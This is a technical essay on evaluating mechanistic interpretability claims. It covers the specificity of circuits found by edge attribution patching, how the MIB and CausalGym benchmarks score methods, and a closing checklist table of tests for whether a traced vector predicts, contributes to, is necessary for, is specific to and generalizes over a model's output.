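Circuits of whole components are consistent across examples but hardly specific. Using neurons instead makes the circuits specific, but they then change from one example to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

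The lack of specificity is partly a result of the units. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP layers. The top 10% is 23 components, and in the circuits from edge attribution patching, these are almost entirely MLP layers. Removing most of a model's MLP layers would damage its performance on any task. The study's control removes a random set of the same size and type, but it can't include components from the circuit, so in such cases it has few MLP layers left to choose from.

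The choice of scoring method affected these circuits more than the choice of task did. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while the circuits that edge attribution patching found for different tasks shared 56%.

Dunefsky and Cohan chose their longer paths on a single pair of prompts, so these could have the same weakness of appearing for every task. But the study doesn't test directions within a component. Two tasks can both use head 6::6 but depend on different vectors passing through it, so a shared head doesn't rule out a task-specific feature. To test the vector, a researcher would have to project it out of the activation and measure accuracy on both the original task and unrelated ones.

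New examples from an old template are too similar to the originals to test whether the vector generalizes. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, the inflated effects of trained directions persisted on held-out examples of the same kind but often disappeared when the researchers changed the template or how they built the pairs. The occupation vector was tested on 200 names but only three templates, and all the names were single tokens. Testing it on longer names, new sentence structures and descriptions such as "my daughter" would show whether it still predicts the output.

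### What benchmarks measure

Benchmarks make these tests comparable across methods, but each covers only some of the claims a researcher might make. One of the two tracks in MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, scores circuits on faithfulness. Edge attribution patching came close to a perfect score on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, which is strong evidence that the circuit it found is enough to do the task. But the benchmark doesn't test that circuit on other tasks, so a high score doesn't show that its components are specific to this one.

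The second track tests something closer to the claim made about a traced vector. The researcher specifies an intermediate variable, such as the position of the correct answer, and the method must find the part of the activation that encodes it. The score is how often swapping that part between two prompts produces the output expected from swapping the variable. Distributed alignment search did best on this track, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

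Inflated effects make such rankings harder to interpret. On CausalGym, a similar benchmark that scores the size of the effect, distributed alignment search has a median score two to three times that of patching the whole activation. A traced vector that gave the correct effect would rank below distributed alignment search. MIB's second track counts successes instead of adding up effect sizes, so an inflated effect doesn't raise the score on pairs where patching the whole activation already flips the answer. Dunefsky and Cohan published before MIB existed and report no comparable score for their vectors.

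Tests that delete input tokens have a different weakness. They can show that a method finds influential tokens, but not that it explains a particular observable. Chen and colleagues also ran their token-removal test on 300 sentences, scoring how much faster the prediction fell when they removed the most relevant tokens first. UNPACK scored 0.085 and a random ranking scored −0.001. However, a rival method, Information Flow Routes, scored 0.084, even though its token scores don't depend on which output it is meant to explain.

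### A checklist for a traced vector

The table pairs each claim about a traced vector with a test that could refute it. Every test should run on prompts that the researcher didn't use to choose the path or approximate an MLP.

| Claim | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts the output | Correlate the dot product with the observable, both overall and within each group of prompts. Score a regression and a plain group label on the same prompts. | The correlation disappears within the groups, or the group label does just as well. |
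| Its path contributes | Patch the path with everything else frozen and compare the change with the predicted one. Repeat on prompts without the task. | The size or sign is wrong, or the contribution is the same without the task. |
| It is necessary | Replace the activation's component along the vector with its average and let later layers recompute. Do the same with random directions. | The output changes no more than it does for random directions. If later components have compensated, the path may still contribute in the intact model. |
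| It is specific | Make the same change on unrelated tasks and ordinary text. | Other tasks suffer about as much as the original one. |
| It generalizes | Repeat the tests with new templates, longer names and other wordings of the same property. | The results hold only for the original templates. |
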